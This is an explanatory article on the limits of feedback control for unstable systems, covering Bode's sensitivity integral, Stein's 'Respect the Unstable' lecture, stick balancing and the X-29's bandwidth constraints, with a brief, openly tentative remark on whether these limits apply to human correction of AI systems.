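# Limits on controlling unstable systems, and whether they apply to human correction of AI

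## What do "unstable" and "feedback" mean?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with keeping a system in a desired state, such as an aircraft in level flight or a house at 20 degrees. Its main tool is feedback, which means measuring the system, comparing the measurement with the desired value and acting on the difference. Many systems need only occasional correction because disturbances die away on their own. In an unstable system, a small deviation from the desired state grows by itself unless something corrects it, so the system needs constant correction. Since the 1940s, control theorists have proved, for precisely stated classes of systems, how fast and how strongly any controller must act to keep an unstable system in its desired state. Their usual example is a stick balanced on the palm of a hand, which illustrates most of the basic ideas.

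### The pendulum and the stick

When a weight hanging from a hook by a light rod is nudged, gravity pulls it back towards its lowest point. It swings past and gravity pulls it back again, until friction brings it to rest. If the same rod stands upright with the weight on top, gravity pulls the weight away from the upright position, and pulls harder the further the rod leans. A rod placed exactly in either position would stay there, but nobody can place a rod exactly, and a small error stays small only near the hanging position.

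Stability is therefore a property of a state, not of an object. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a standard textbook, defines it formally. A state is stable if, for any band around it, however narrow, the system never leaves the band as long as it starts close enough to the state. The state is unstable if, for some band, no starting point is close enough to guarantee this.

That definition leaves out speed, and speed is what makes one unstable system harder to control than another. For the stick, speed takes a few lines of algebra. Let the rod have length ℓ, with all its mass at the top, and let θ be the angle by which it leans from the vertical, in radians. The part of gravity that acts across the rod accelerates the mass by g sin θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The mass moves on a circle of radius ℓ, so its acceleration is also ℓ times θ″, the rate at which the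 angle's own rate of change changes. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ (the gap is 2 percent at 20 degrees), which leaves

θ″ = (g/ℓ) θ.

Try a solution of the form e^(pt), where t is time. Differentiating twice multiplies it by p², so p² must equal g/ℓ. There are two such solutions, one growing and one shrinking, and the lean is a mixture of them:

θ(t) = A e^(pt) + B e^(−pt), with p = √(g/ℓ).

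The growing part soon outweighs the shrinking part unless A is exactly zero, and even a slight breath of air makes A nonzero. The number p is the divergence rate. Engineers also call it the unstable pole, where a "pole" is one of the exponents that solve a system's equation of motion. Growth at rate p doubles the lean every 0.69/p seconds, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69.

| Length of stick | Divergence rate p | Doubling time | Growth of a small lean in half a second |
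|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.8 rad/s | 0.38 s | 2.5 times |
| 1 m | 3.1 rad/s | 0.22 s | 4.8 times |
| 0.3 m | 5.7 rad/s | 0.12 s | 17 times |
| 0.1 m | 9.9 rad/s | 0.07 s | 140 times |

If a person balancing the 3-metre stick does nothing for a third of a second, its lean slightly less than doubles. In the same time, the lean of a 10-centimetre stick doubles more than four times. This may sound backwards. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) notes that tall objects usually seem less stable than short ones. They seem less stable because a smaller push topples them. A wardrobe topples at a smaller push than a low chest of the same depth, but it falls more slowly, so someone trying to catch it has more time.

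The equation for a hanging pendulum differs only by a minus sign, θ″ = −(g/ℓ) θ, and its solutions are oscillations instead of exponentials. For a 1-metre pendulum, √(g/ℓ) is 3.1 radians per second, the same as for a 1-metre upright stick, but the pendulum makes one full swing every two seconds at that rate.

The table makes a few simplifications. A real stick has its mass spread along its length, and Leong and Doyle show that a uniform one behaves like a point mass at two-thirds of the length. A 1-metre broom handle therefore diverges at 3.8 radians per second and doubles its lean every 0.18 seconds. The hand also moves, which speeds up the fall by about 1.5 percent for a 100-gram stick on an arm of 3.25 kilograms. A stick that starts leaning but motionless takes longer to double its lean the first time (1.3/p instead of 0.69/p), because the shrinking solution has not yet died out. None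 of this changes the main effect of length, which is that a stick four times shorter diverges twice as fast.

A divergence rate can describe any quantity that drifts from its target at a rate proportional to how far it has already drifted, on any timescale. A divergence rate of 0.1 per month means the drift doubles about every seven months.

### The loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and whatever measures it and acts on it the controller. When a person balances a stick, the plant is the stick, and the controller is the person's eyes, brain and arm. The two form a loop because the hand moves the stick, and the person sees the stick move and adjusts the hand.

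A thermostat runs the same loop on a stable plant. It measures the room, compares the reading with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Åström and Murray point out that even this loop has to allow for a delay in the heating, so a good thermostat switches the heater off a little before the room reaches the set temperature. Otherwise the room overshoots, cools too far, and overshoots again.

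The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft is an early example of a person providing the feedback that stabilises an unstable machine. Other designers were trying to build stable aeroplanes, which were easier to fly but poor at manoeuvring. The Wrights accepted instability in exchange for manoeuvrability, so the pilot had to adjust the front rudder constantly, which was tiring. According to Åström and Murray, the plane would crash if the pilot let go of the stick. Within about a decade, the inventor Sperry had built an autopilot that sensed the aircraft's orientation with gyroscopes and moved the controls by itself. It won a prize for the safest aeroplane in Paris in 1914. An unstable design can therefore be a reasonable choice, as long as a good enough controller is always working.

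Feedback can also do harm. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls because the loop keeps amplifying its own output. A controller that acts on a bad measurement passes the measurement's error on to the plant. Late feedback can make the loop unstable even when the plant is stable. A chapter on stability from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that delay around the loop can make a strong controller overcorrect, and that errors grow if the overcorrection is larger than the original error. For example, if a controller answers every error with a correction two and a half times its size, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. The relevant delay is the correction delay, which is the time from when a deviation appears to when a correction takes effect, including detecting, deciding and acting.

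### Frequency, S and T

Engineers judge a loop by how it treats disturbances of different frequencies, where frequency measures how quickly a disturbance varies. A draught that pushes a stick one way and back over ten seconds has a low frequency, and a tremor in the hand has a high one. Any disturbance is a sum of pure waves of different frequencies, so engineers can study each wave alone and add up the results. The unit is again radians per second, and one full cycle per second equals about 6.28 radians per second. The divergence rate has the same unit, so it can be compared directly with frequency, and much of the theory consists of such comparisons.

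Now follow a wave of some frequency once around the loop, through the controller and then the plant. It comes back larger or smaller than it was, and late. The loop gain L, the product of controller and plant, records both the change in size and the lateness at that frequency. (Mathematically L is a complex number, whose angle holds the lateness.)

Suppose a disturbance would shift the controlled quantity by d if there were no feedback. With feedback the quantity ends up at some smaller or larger deviation y. The loop takes off L times whatever deviation it sees, and it sees y plus the measurement error n. So y = d − L(y + n), and solving for y gives

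y = S d − T n, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S is the sensitivity: the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without. Below 1, feedback helps, and above 1 it makes matters worse. T is the complementary sensitivity, which measures how strongly measurement noise reaches the controlled quantity. The two always add up to 1. (If the plant is unstable, an error "without feedback" has no fixed size, and engineers simply take 1/(1 + L) as the definition of S.)

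For example, with L = 9, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9, so the loop removes nine-tenths of a disturbance but lets through nine-tenths of the noise. With L = 0.1, S is 0.91 and T is 0.09, so the loop removes little of the disturbance and lets through little of the noise. A typical design therefore has a large L for slow waves, where most disturbances lie, and a small L for fast ones, where most sensor noise lies.

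If the wave comes back half a cycle late, its peaks fall where its troughs should be, which makes L negative. With L = −0.5, S is 2, and the controller doubles the disturbance it was meant to remove. With L = −1, the denominator is zero and the loop can keep oscillating with no disturbance at all. A delay of 0.2 seconds alone puts a wave half a cycle late at 15.7 radians per second, or two and a half cycles per second, so a loop with that delay must respond only weakly by that frequency. In every real loop, S exceeds 1 at some frequencies, and Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives customary tolerances of at most 2 for the peak of S and about 1.25 for the peak of T.

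Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which control is effective, usually everything from zero up to some limit. Authors read the limit off either S or T, and the two readings can differ greatly. The lecture notes *Limitations for SISO systems* (systems with a single input and a single output) give an example in which the bandwidth read from T is about 1 radian per second, but S shows that the loop rejects disturbances only up to 0.036 radians per second, or almost three minutes per cycle. The reading from S is more informative about holding an unstable system in place, so "bandwidth" here means that reading unless stated otherwise.

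### From telephone amplifiers to Stein's lecture

The theory began with telephones. A long-distance call in the 1920s passed through hundreds of amplifiers, and the small distortion that each one added built up. On 2 August 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, thought of a solution while crossing the Hudson by ferry on his way to work, and sketched it on a page of *The New York Times*. His design fed an amplifier's output back to its input in reverse, which reduced the amplification but cancelled the distortion. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* reproduces Black's recollections, including that the US Patent Office took nine years to grant the patent because it did not at first believe that the circuit would work.

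The doubt was reasonable, because amplifiers with feedback could break into oscillation, which the engineers called singing, and it was not obvious why Black's did not. In 1932 his colleague Harry Nyquist published a rule for predicting which amplifiers would oscillate. Another Bell engineer, Hendrik Bode, then worked out what feedback amplifiers could and could not achieve, and published the results in *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945). He found, for example, that reducing errors at some frequencies increases them at others. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) dates the study of feedback's limits from Bode's work and credits Isaac Horowitz with extending it to control systems in the 1960s, at first only for stable plants.

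The version for unstable plants became widely known through the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, which Gunter Stein gave in Tampa, Florida, on 14 December 1989. Stein had spent his career designing aircraft controls at Honeywell while teaching part-time at MIT. In the lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) complained that his field had come to prize abstract mathematics over the physical consequences of control, just as society was letting engineers run increasingly dangerous machines. The lecture circulated on videotape, and Lund University built it into all its courses on control design. It was published in print in August 2003.

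The printed version, Stein (2003), rests on three facts, one of which is that unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones by an amount that one can calculate. Stein illustrated this with sticks. He could balance a long one in front of an audience, found a shorter one harder, and could not balance a very short one at all. He explained this by comparing the divergence rate with the bandwidth of the person or the hardware.

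Another is that the controller of an unstable system is operationally critical. A failed thermostat leaves the house cold, but when the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, in Stein's words, "you eject or you die". Even the best electronics of his day failed about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several copies and let them vote. Outvoting one failed copy takes three copies, and outvoting two takes five. Voting doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy has it. The X-29, an experimental aircraft that Stein had worked on, therefore carried three digital channels, backed up by three analogue ones with simpler control laws. The controller of a stable system can also be critical. Stein's example is the Airbus A320, a stable airliner with electronic controls, where a complete loss of control just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

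Stein also noted that a feedback loop around an unstable system is stable only locally, because every real controller has a limit to how hard or how fast it can push. A hand balancing a stick can move fast enough to get back under it when the stick is near upright, but beyond some angle it cannot, however skilled the person is. A loop can therefore pass every test with small disturbances and still fail at the first large one.

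If errors in rapidly improving AI systems also grow by themselves, the people who correct those systems might face the same kind of speed requirement. The theorems cover specific classes of systems, and it is not yet settled whether AI development belongs to any of them or only resembles them.

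## Why can feedback not shrink errors at every frequency?

Every controller takes some time to respond, so its corrections to fast disturbances arrive late. In most physical loops, the loop gain L falls with the square of the frequency at high frequencies, and signals return about half a cycle late. L is then a small negative number and S is slightly above 1, so the controller enlarges some fast errors while it shrinks slow ones. Hendrik Bode proved that for any stable plant and stable controller, the enlargement at some frequencies exactly balances the reduction at others.

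### Bode's integral

Bode's sensitivity integral adds up the natural logarithm of S over all frequencies. For a stable plant and controller,

∫ ln|S| dω = 0, with ω running from 0 to infinity.

The bars denote the size of S, which is a complex number, like L. The logarithm of that size is negative where feedback shrinks errors and positive where feedback amplifies them. A size of ½ gives −0.69, a size of 2 gives +0.69, and a size of 1, where feedback makes no difference, gives 0. If a designer halves the errors over a band 1 radian per second wide, then errors elsewhere have to double over a band of the same width, or grow by 10 percent over a band about 7 radians per second wide. Frequency is measured on a linear scale, so the band from 0 to 1 counts as much as the band from 100 to 101.

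If L has unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on, the total is positive:

∫ ln|S| dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …).

When the system is unstable, harm exceeds help by an amount that depends only on the sum of the divergence rates. For a 1-metre stick with its mass at the top, the divergence rate p is 3.1 radians per second and the excess is 9.8. If a deviation oscillates as it grows, its pole is a complex number, and only the real part, the growth rate, enters the sum. Stein adds that any unstable poles in the controller also enter the sum, so an unstable controller increases the excess.

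Bode's own version covered only stable loops. Isaac Horowitz tried to extend it to unstable plants in 1963, but Seron and colleagues record that his formula lacked a term. Freudenberg and Looze published the correct version for unstable plants in 1985, in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*. Stein first heard the result in Freudenberg's 1983 talk, where he remembered someone remarking that it was "just a version of Jensen's theorem", an old result in mathematics. He suspected that the remark led some listeners to undervalue the result. Even the stable version had come up only once in his own training as a control engineer, in an optional textbook chapter.

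### A worked example

Take a plant whose deviation grows at a rate of 1 radian per second, so that it doubles every 0.69 seconds. The controller pushes back with five times the deviation, through a motor that needs about a twentieth of a second to respond. The loop gain is

L(s) = 100/((s − 1)(s + 20)).

The letter s is the exponent of a signal e^(st). For a pure wave of frequency ω, s equals jω, where j is the square root of −1. A positive real s describes a signal that grows exponentially. The factor s − 1 comes from the plant and makes L infinite at s = 1, the unstable pole. The factor s + 20 comes from the motor. Some algebra gives

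S = 1/(1 + L) = (s − 1)(s + 20)/(s² + 19s + 80).

The denominator is zero at s = −6.3 and at s = −12.7. These are the poles of the closed loop, and since both are negative, deviations die away and the loop is stable. Setting s = jω and squaring the size gives

|S|² = (ω⁴ + 401ω² + 400)/(ω⁴ + 201ω² + 6400).

At zero frequency this is 400/6400, so S is 0.25 and the loop cuts a constant disturbance to a quarter of its size. The numerator and denominator are equal when 200ω² = 6000, at about 5.5 radians per second. Above that frequency S stays above 1. It peaks at 1.19 near 12 radians per second, then falls back towards 1 without reaching it. The integral is −2.94 below 5.5 radians per second and +6.08 above it. The sum is 3.14, which is π times the divergence rate of 1.

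*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives a quicker way to check the total. Its formula, slightly rearranged, needs only the speed of each pole, meaning how fast the corresponding signal grows or decays. The integral equals π/2 times the difference between the total speed of L's poles and the total speed of the closed-loop poles. In the example, the speeds are 1 and 20 for L and 6.3 and 12.7 for the closed loop, so the difference is 21 − 19 = 2 and the integral is again π.

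A stronger controller moves the areas about but leaves their difference alone. In the table below, only the strength of the push changes.

| Push per unit of deviation | S for a constant disturbance | Feedback helps below | Peak of S | Area of help | Area of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | nowhere | 1.11 at 4.5 rad/s | 0 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.5 rad/s | 1.19 at 12 rad/s | 2.94 | 6.08 |
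| 20 | 0.05 | 13.4 rad/s | 1.52 at 22 rad/s | 14.76 | 17.90 |

In the top row, the controller stabilises the plant but doesn't shrink a disturbance at any frequency. The 3.14 is required for stability alone. Anything beyond stability, such as better rejection of slow disturbances, adds equal amounts to both areas.

### Why the total cannot change

The proof starts from the value of S at s = p. The loop gain L is infinite there, so S(p) = 1/(1 + L(p)) = 0. This interpolation condition holds for every stabilising controller. A controller whose response is zero at p would cancel the infinity, but the instability would continue inside the plant, where the controller could not affect it.

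The next ingredient is a fact about averages. When a metal plate has settled to a steady temperature, the temperature at any point inside it is a weighted average of the temperatures along its edge, and nearby parts of the edge count most. The logarithm of the size of a function f(s) behaves in the same way over the right half-plane, which is the set of all s with positive real part, as long as f has no poles or zeros there and doesn't grow too fast. The edge of the right half-plane is the line s = jω, where the pure waves lie. Poisson's formula supplies the weights. For a positive real number x, and with ω again running from 0 to infinity,

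ln|f(x)| = (2/π) ∫ ln|f(jω)| · x/(x² + ω²) dω.

S itself does not qualify. It has no poles in the right half-plane, because the loop is stable, but it has a zero at p. So multiply the zero away and use

f(s) = S(s) · (s + p)/(s − p).

At every frequency ω, jω + p and jω − p have the same magnitude, so the extra factor has magnitude 1 and |f| equals |S| along the whole imaginary axis.

Now we multiply both sides of Poisson's formula by x and let x grow very large. On the right, x²/(x² + ω²) approaches 1, which leaves (2/π) ∫ ln|S| dω. On the left, x ln((x + p)/(x − p)) approaches 2p. The other term, x ln|S(x)|, is close to −x L(x) when L is small, so it vanishes if L falls as fast as 1/x². Therefore ∫ ln|S| dω = πp. With several unstable poles, each needs its own extra factor and contributes its own p. If there are no unstable poles, the integral is zero. Jensen's theorem expresses the same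 averaging property for a disc instead of a half-plane, which explains the remark in San Antonio.

### What if L falls off more slowly?

The last step of the proof used the condition that L falls at least as fast as 1/s². In terms of the formula for L, its denominator must have a degree at least two higher than its numerator. If L falls only as fast as K/s for some constant K, then x L(x) approaches K, and the result gains a correction term:

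∫ ln|S| dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …) − πK/2.

The correction allows some idealized loops to shrink errors at every frequency. With L = 9/(s + 1), for example, S is below 1 at every frequency, and the integral is −14.1. Seron and colleagues interpret K as the speed at which the output of L starts to move when it receives a sudden, constant command. The exception is thus for loops that respond at full speed from the first instant, and no loop with a real motor does. Chen's lecture slides from the University of Washington, *principles of feedback design*, explain that mechanical systems usually take in a force and put out a position or a velocity, so their gain falls off at least as fast as 1/s, and usually faster.

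Adding a motor to the example, even one that responds in a hundredth of a second, brings the total back to zero. S is now above 1 at every frequency beyond 23 radians per second, with a peak of 1.06 near 54. The controller would always have amplified errors at high frequencies, but the simpler model didn't show it. A pure delay has the same effect. Seron and colleagues prove that if the loop contains any delay, the correction term disappears even when the rest of L falls only as fast as 1/s.

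### Moving dirt

Pushing S down at some frequencies makes it rise at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Stein preferred to think of it as a conservation law. Control theory had no name for the conserved quantity, the summed logarithm of S, so he proposed "dirt". He compared the designer to a ditch digger. A designer who wants small errors at low frequencies digs a ditch there, and the dirt piles up at other frequencies. Good tools help the designer choose where the dirt goes, but they don't remove any. If the plant is unstable, the designer starts with a pile of size πp already on the site.

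Stein also compared designers who rely on optimisation software to people steering a digging machine by remote control from a workstation. The machine digs as deep as its settings allow, and the operator may not look at where the dirt has gone until the controller is running on the real hardware. According to Stein, this happened to the teams designing the X-29, who found out only late that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its equipment.

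*What's New is What's Old*, a paper on controlling the orientation of spacecraft, describes the same trade-off. The better the controller rejects slow disturbances, the more it amplifies those in a "penalty region" just above the frequency up to which it works. Satellite engineers used the integral to guide a re-tuning, and the paper recommends the integral to designers because it links how close a loop is to instability with how fast the loop responds.

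### Can the harm be spread thinly?

The integral fixes the area of the mound but not its width. Since frequencies run to infinity, the mathematics allows a designer to spread that area over such a wide range that it does no noticeable harm anywhere. Spreading an area of π with S no higher than 1.01 takes a range about 316 radians per second wide, and with S no higher than 1.001 it takes about 3,140. The worked example already does some of this, because 2.34 of its 6.08 units of harm lie above 40 radians per second, where S is never more than about 1.05.

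Stein answered that spreading the amplification of errors thinly over a wide band of high frequencies requires the controller and all the hardware to respond accurately there, even where they do nothing useful. For S to stay at 1.01 across the band, 1 + L must keep a size of 0.99. L must therefore move along a circle around the point −1, with its size and phase lag changing together in exactly the right way, so keeping L small is not enough. Real hardware cannot do this, because structures bend, computers take only so many measurements per second, motors run out of power, and at high enough frequencies nobody has a good model of the plant.

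Gunter Stein called the highest frequency at which the hardware still behaves as the designer expects the available bandwidth. Beyond it, the designer can only make sure that L dies away quickly. The available bandwidth depends on the equipment, not the control law, and is always finite. Seron and colleagues calculate that if L is no larger than 0.01 at 40 radians per second and falls as the inverse square of frequency above that, the area under the log-sensitivity curve above 40 is at most 0.6. Nearly all the reduction and amplification of errors therefore has to happen below the limit.

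The cost rises steeply as the space shrinks. Suppose the designer of the worked example wants to keep the same ditch, with its area of 2.94, and spreads the mound of 6.08 evenly between 5.5 radians per second and the available bandwidth. S in that range then depends on the hardware as follows:

| Available bandwidth | S across the mound |
|---|---|
| 80 rad/s | 1.09 |
| 30 rad/s | 1.28 |
| 15 rad/s | 1.9 |
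| 10 rad/s | 3.8 |

Engineers usually tolerate a sensitivity peak of no more than 2. At a peak of 3.8, the size of 1 + L is only 0.26. The loop oscillates when 1 + L reaches zero, so a modest error in the plant model could cause this.

Estimating the available bandwidth takes some judgement. Grauer (2025), at NASA, rechecked the X-29 calculation in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. He confirmed the general argument but disputed the source of the limit of 40 radians per second. Stein had attributed it partly to the bending of the airframe, but according to NASA's records the first bending occurs at about 70. The objection therefore fails for any real loop, though exactly how much errors must grow at some frequencies depends on a bandwidth estimate that engineers can disagree about.

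### Plants that first move the wrong way

For some plants the dirt cannot go to high frequencies even if the hardware is perfect. To move a balanced stick to the right, the hand must first move a little to the left, so that the stick leans in the direction of travel. Mathematically, such a plant has a zero in the right half-plane, which means a positive number q with L(q) = 0. Then S(q) = 1 for every controller. Putting x = q into Poisson's formula, with the zero of S at p removed as before, gives

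(2/π) ∫ ln|S| · q/(q² + ω²) dω = ln((q + p)/|q − p|).

Freudenberg and Looze derived this kind of relation in the same 1985 paper. The weights, including the factor 2/π, add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of ln|S|. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so |S| must reach at least (q + p)/|q − p| at some frequency. The weights also shrink as the frequency rises, so slightly larger errors spread over high frequencies add almost nothing to the average and cannot offset a large reduction at low frequencies.

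For a divergence rate of 1, the peak is at least 1.22 with a zero at 10, 3 with a zero at 2, and 21 with a zero at 1.1. Seron and colleagues discuss a pendulum standing on a cart, where the controller measures only the cart's position. If the pendulum's mass is a tenth of the cart's, the divergence rate p is only 5 percent larger than the zero q, and the formula gives a peak of at least 42, so no controller can do well. They advise changing the instruments to measure the pendulum's angle directly, which removes the zero.

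A stable plant with such a zero has no πp term, but the weights still restrict it. Half of the total weight lies below the frequency q, so if a designer holds S at 0.1 or less up to q, S must reach at least 10 at some higher frequency. Holding S at 0.1 up to only half of q lowers the minimum peak to 2.6, while holding it there up to twice q raises the minimum peak to more than 200. Bruce Francis and George Zames published this effect in 1984.

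### Several inputs and outputs

Many machines have more than one thing to control and more than one way to act. The X-29 adjusted its pitch with canards near the nose, flaps on the wings and strakes at the tail. S is then a matrix, and it can shrink an error in one direction while it enlarges an error in another. The conserved quantity is the integral over frequency of the logarithm of the size of S's determinant. That size is the product of the gains in the separate directions, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A designer can accept larger errors in one channel to get smaller errors in another, as well as trading between frequencies, but the integral is still π times the sum of the unstable poles when L falls off fast enough. Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that this total depends only on the poles and not on the directions in which the instabilities act.

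In *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, Lavretsky and Wise recently revised the formula for several inputs and outputs so that it no longer needs any condition on how fast L falls off. They express the integral as a difference between the poles of the plant without feedback and the poles with it. An earlier draft by other researchers had reached a similar formula. Lavretsky and Wise applied theirs to models of the X-29A, Stein's example, and designed a controller with an extra part that adapts during flight. Without the condition, the formula covers more models, but real hardware still has limited bandwidth.

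### Nonlinear controllers

The argument so far assumes that the controller is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output, and that its behavior does not change over time. A controller that is nonlinear or changes over time might escape the limit, as a nonlinear device already beats a related rule. That rule, another of Bode's theorems, links how fast a linear device's gain falls with frequency to how late its output waves are. *Loop Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, describes the device. An ordinary integrator, which keeps a running total of the error, makes every wave a quarter of a cycle late, or 90 degrees. The version that J. C. Clegg published in 1958 resets its total to zero whenever the error changes sign, which reduces the delay to about 38 degrees.

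The sensitivity integral is harder to avoid. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) allows the controller to be nonlinear, to change over time and to perform any computation, as long as it is causal, meaning that it cannot use information from the future. S = 1/(1 + L) is undefined for such a controller, so the paper defines a substitute that compares the strength of each frequency in a random disturbance with its strength in the remaining error. The paper works in discrete time, where measurements and corrections come in separate steps.

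Their argument starts from the fact that at every step the disturbance contains something new that nobody could have predicted from the past. The controller can add to the error only a quantity computed from earlier data, and adding a known quantity to an unknown one doesn't make it any less unknown. So, step for step, the error is at least as unpredictable as the disturbance. A signal's unpredictability, as defined in Claude Shannon's information theory, sets a minimum for the average logarithm of its strength over all frequencies. Therefore, when the random inputs follow a bell curve, the average logarithm of the substitute for S cannot be negative. If the plant is unstable, the average must be at least a positive amount that depends on the unstable poles.

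The frequency version of this result needs a linear plant and an error that settles into a steady statistical pattern. The statement about unpredictability needs neither. Martins and colleagues point out that it also holds for nonlinear plants if the loop contains a delay of at least one step. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) credits Zang and Iglesias (2003) with a nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on information theory, and notes that limits of this kind also cover controllers that learn from data. A neural network that steers a plant using only past measurements is subject to these limits like any other controller.

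### Knowing the disturbance in advance

The argument fails if the controller knows something about the future. Martins and colleagues had in mind animals that see a blow coming and brace for it, as well as navigation systems. In their model, a sensor observes the disturbance before it arrives and sends a warning to the controller through a channel that carries at most C bits per step. The minimum for the average base-2 logarithm of S then drops by exactly C.

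For a stable plant, a warning of one bit per step could therefore halve the error at every frequency, which no feedback controller can do without it. With an unlimited channel, the controller would receive the whole disturbance beforehand and could cancel it, and with no channel Bode's limit applies again. Martins and colleagues also construct a case that reaches the new minimum, using a channel with ordinary random noise and a plant that a stable linear controller can stabilise. For an unstable plant, the first bits of warning only offset the error that the instability adds. The average log amplification of error across frequencies can fall below zero once the channel carries more bits per step than the unstable poles add.

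## How much faster than the instability must the controller be?

For an unstable plant with divergence rate p, error amplification exceeds error reduction by a total of πp, measured on a log scale across all frequencies. Nearly all of this excess must fall below the hardware's available bandwidth. If the hardware is much faster than the instability, the excess is spread over a wide range of frequencies and does little harm. If the two speeds are close, the sensitivity S becomes large, and a small mistake in the designer's model can make the loop unstable.

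### The lowest possible peak

Call the available bandwidth W. The peak of S is lowest when S has one constant value s at every frequency up to W and equals 1 above it. The area under ln S is then W ln s, and it has to equal πp, so

s = e^(πp/W).

Any other curve with the same area rises above s somewhere, because a curve's maximum is never smaller than its average. The value of s depends only on the ratio of W to p, and halving that ratio squares s. Stability alone requires a peak of at least s, even when S never falls below 1 and the feedback does not shrink errors at any frequency.

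A large S leaves little room for error in the designer's model. If S has size s, the loop gain L is at a distance of 1/s from −1, the value at which a loop oscillates by itself. The real L always differs a little from the one the designer calculates, perhaps because the aircraft carries more fuel or a motor is weaker than specified. If the difference moves L past −1, the loop becomes unstable.

When S has constant size s, L moves along a circle of radius 1/s around −1, so geometry gives the errors the loop can tolerate. Engineers usually quote these as a gain margin and a phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's real strength can differ from the model. With an unstable plant it has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because too weak a push fails to stop the deviation. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate at its crossover, the frequency where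 L has size 1, measured in degrees with 360 to a full cycle.

| W/p | Lowest peak of S | Loop strength may rise to | Loop strength may fall to | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.9 times | 54% | 51° |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.7 times | 58% | 43° |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 times | 65% | 31° |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.26 times | 83% | 12° |
| 1 | 23 | 1.05 times | 96% | 2.5° |

As W shrinks, s rises smoothly and steeply, but the formula gives a finite s for every W, however small. So there is no ratio in the table at which control becomes impossible. In the bottom row, though, the designer would have to know the strength of everything in the loop to within about 4 percent.

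Stein used this formula to explain why people cannot balance short sticks. He put a person's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. For a stick with its mass at the top, s is then 1.6 at a length of 3 metres, 2.2 at 1 metre, 4.2 at 30 centimetres and 12 at 10 centimetres. His curves climb sharply below about 45 centimetres, where slight imperfections in the hand's movements are enough to lose the stick. (Reaction time enters here only as one of the things that limit W.)

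### Why the X-29 was so unstable

Grumman built the X-29 aircraft for the US Air Force, NASA and DARPA. Its forward-swept composite wings bent in a way that added lift. An aircraft is unstable in pitch when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If the nose rises slightly, lift increases and raises the nose further. The equations closely resemble those of the stick, with one solution that grows and another that shrinks at about the same rate.

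Designers accept instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, which wastes some of the lift and adds weight. The designers of the X-29 wanted it to be mildly unstable near and above the speed of sound. But the point where the lift acts moves sharply backwards as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is mildly unstable at supersonic speed has its lift much too far forward at subsonic speed, which makes it far more unstable. In some conditions the X-29's divergence rate reached 6 radians per second, so a deviation doubled in 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long, which no pilot could be expected to keep doing for long.

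### What the hardware allowed

Stein went through the loop and estimated how far each element could be trusted.

| Element | Trustworthy up to about | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 120 rad/s or more | The sensors' own response |
| Air flow | 100 rad/s | Air needs about 0.01 s to pass a 2-foot surface at 200 feet per second |
| Hydraulic actuators | 70 rad/s | Valves, compressible fluid and local bending |
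| Airframe | 40 rad/s | The fuselage starts to bend |
| Flight computers | 30–40 rad/s | They sampled the sensors 80 times a second |

The actuators' response already weakens at 20 radians per second, but up to about 70 it weakens in a known way that a designer can allow for. Available bandwidth therefore depends more on how predictable the hardware is than on how strong it is. Stein took 40 radians per second as the available bandwidth of the whole loop. Several elements had limits of roughly this size, so replacing one with something faster would have gained little.

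He also wanted more than bare stability, since an aircraft has to follow its pilot's commands. So he let S rise in proportion to frequency, from zero up to the value s at a frequency W₁, stay at s up to W, and return to 1 above that. Grauer writes out the integral. Up to W₁, S equals sω/W₁, and the area under its logarithm is W₁(ln s − 1). Between W₁ and W the area is (W − W₁) ln s. The sum has to equal πp, which gives

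ln s = (πp + W₁)/W.

With p = 6, W₁ = 3 and W = 40, the right side is 21.8/40, or 0.55, so s is 1.73. Stein gives about 1.75. The instability contributes 18.8 of the 21.8, so giving up performance entirely, by setting W₁ to zero, would lower s only to 1.60.

*Performance Limits and Tradeoffs of Power Systems Synchronization Recovery in Complex-Frequency Representation* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to power grids that have to return to a common rhythm after a disturbance. In these grids too, strongly suppressing slow deviations forces a peak between the slow frequencies and the highest frequency at which recovery still works.

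### Thirty-five degrees instead of forty-five

US military specifications asked for a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two). A peak of 1.75 guarantees a gain margin of 2.3 but a phase margin of only 33 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees, s must be no higher than 1.31. The X-29 had a divergence rate of 6 radians per second and hardware that was trustworthy up to 40. To meet the 1.31 limit, it would have needed either a divergence rate of about 2.5 radians per second or hardware that was trustworthy up to about 82.

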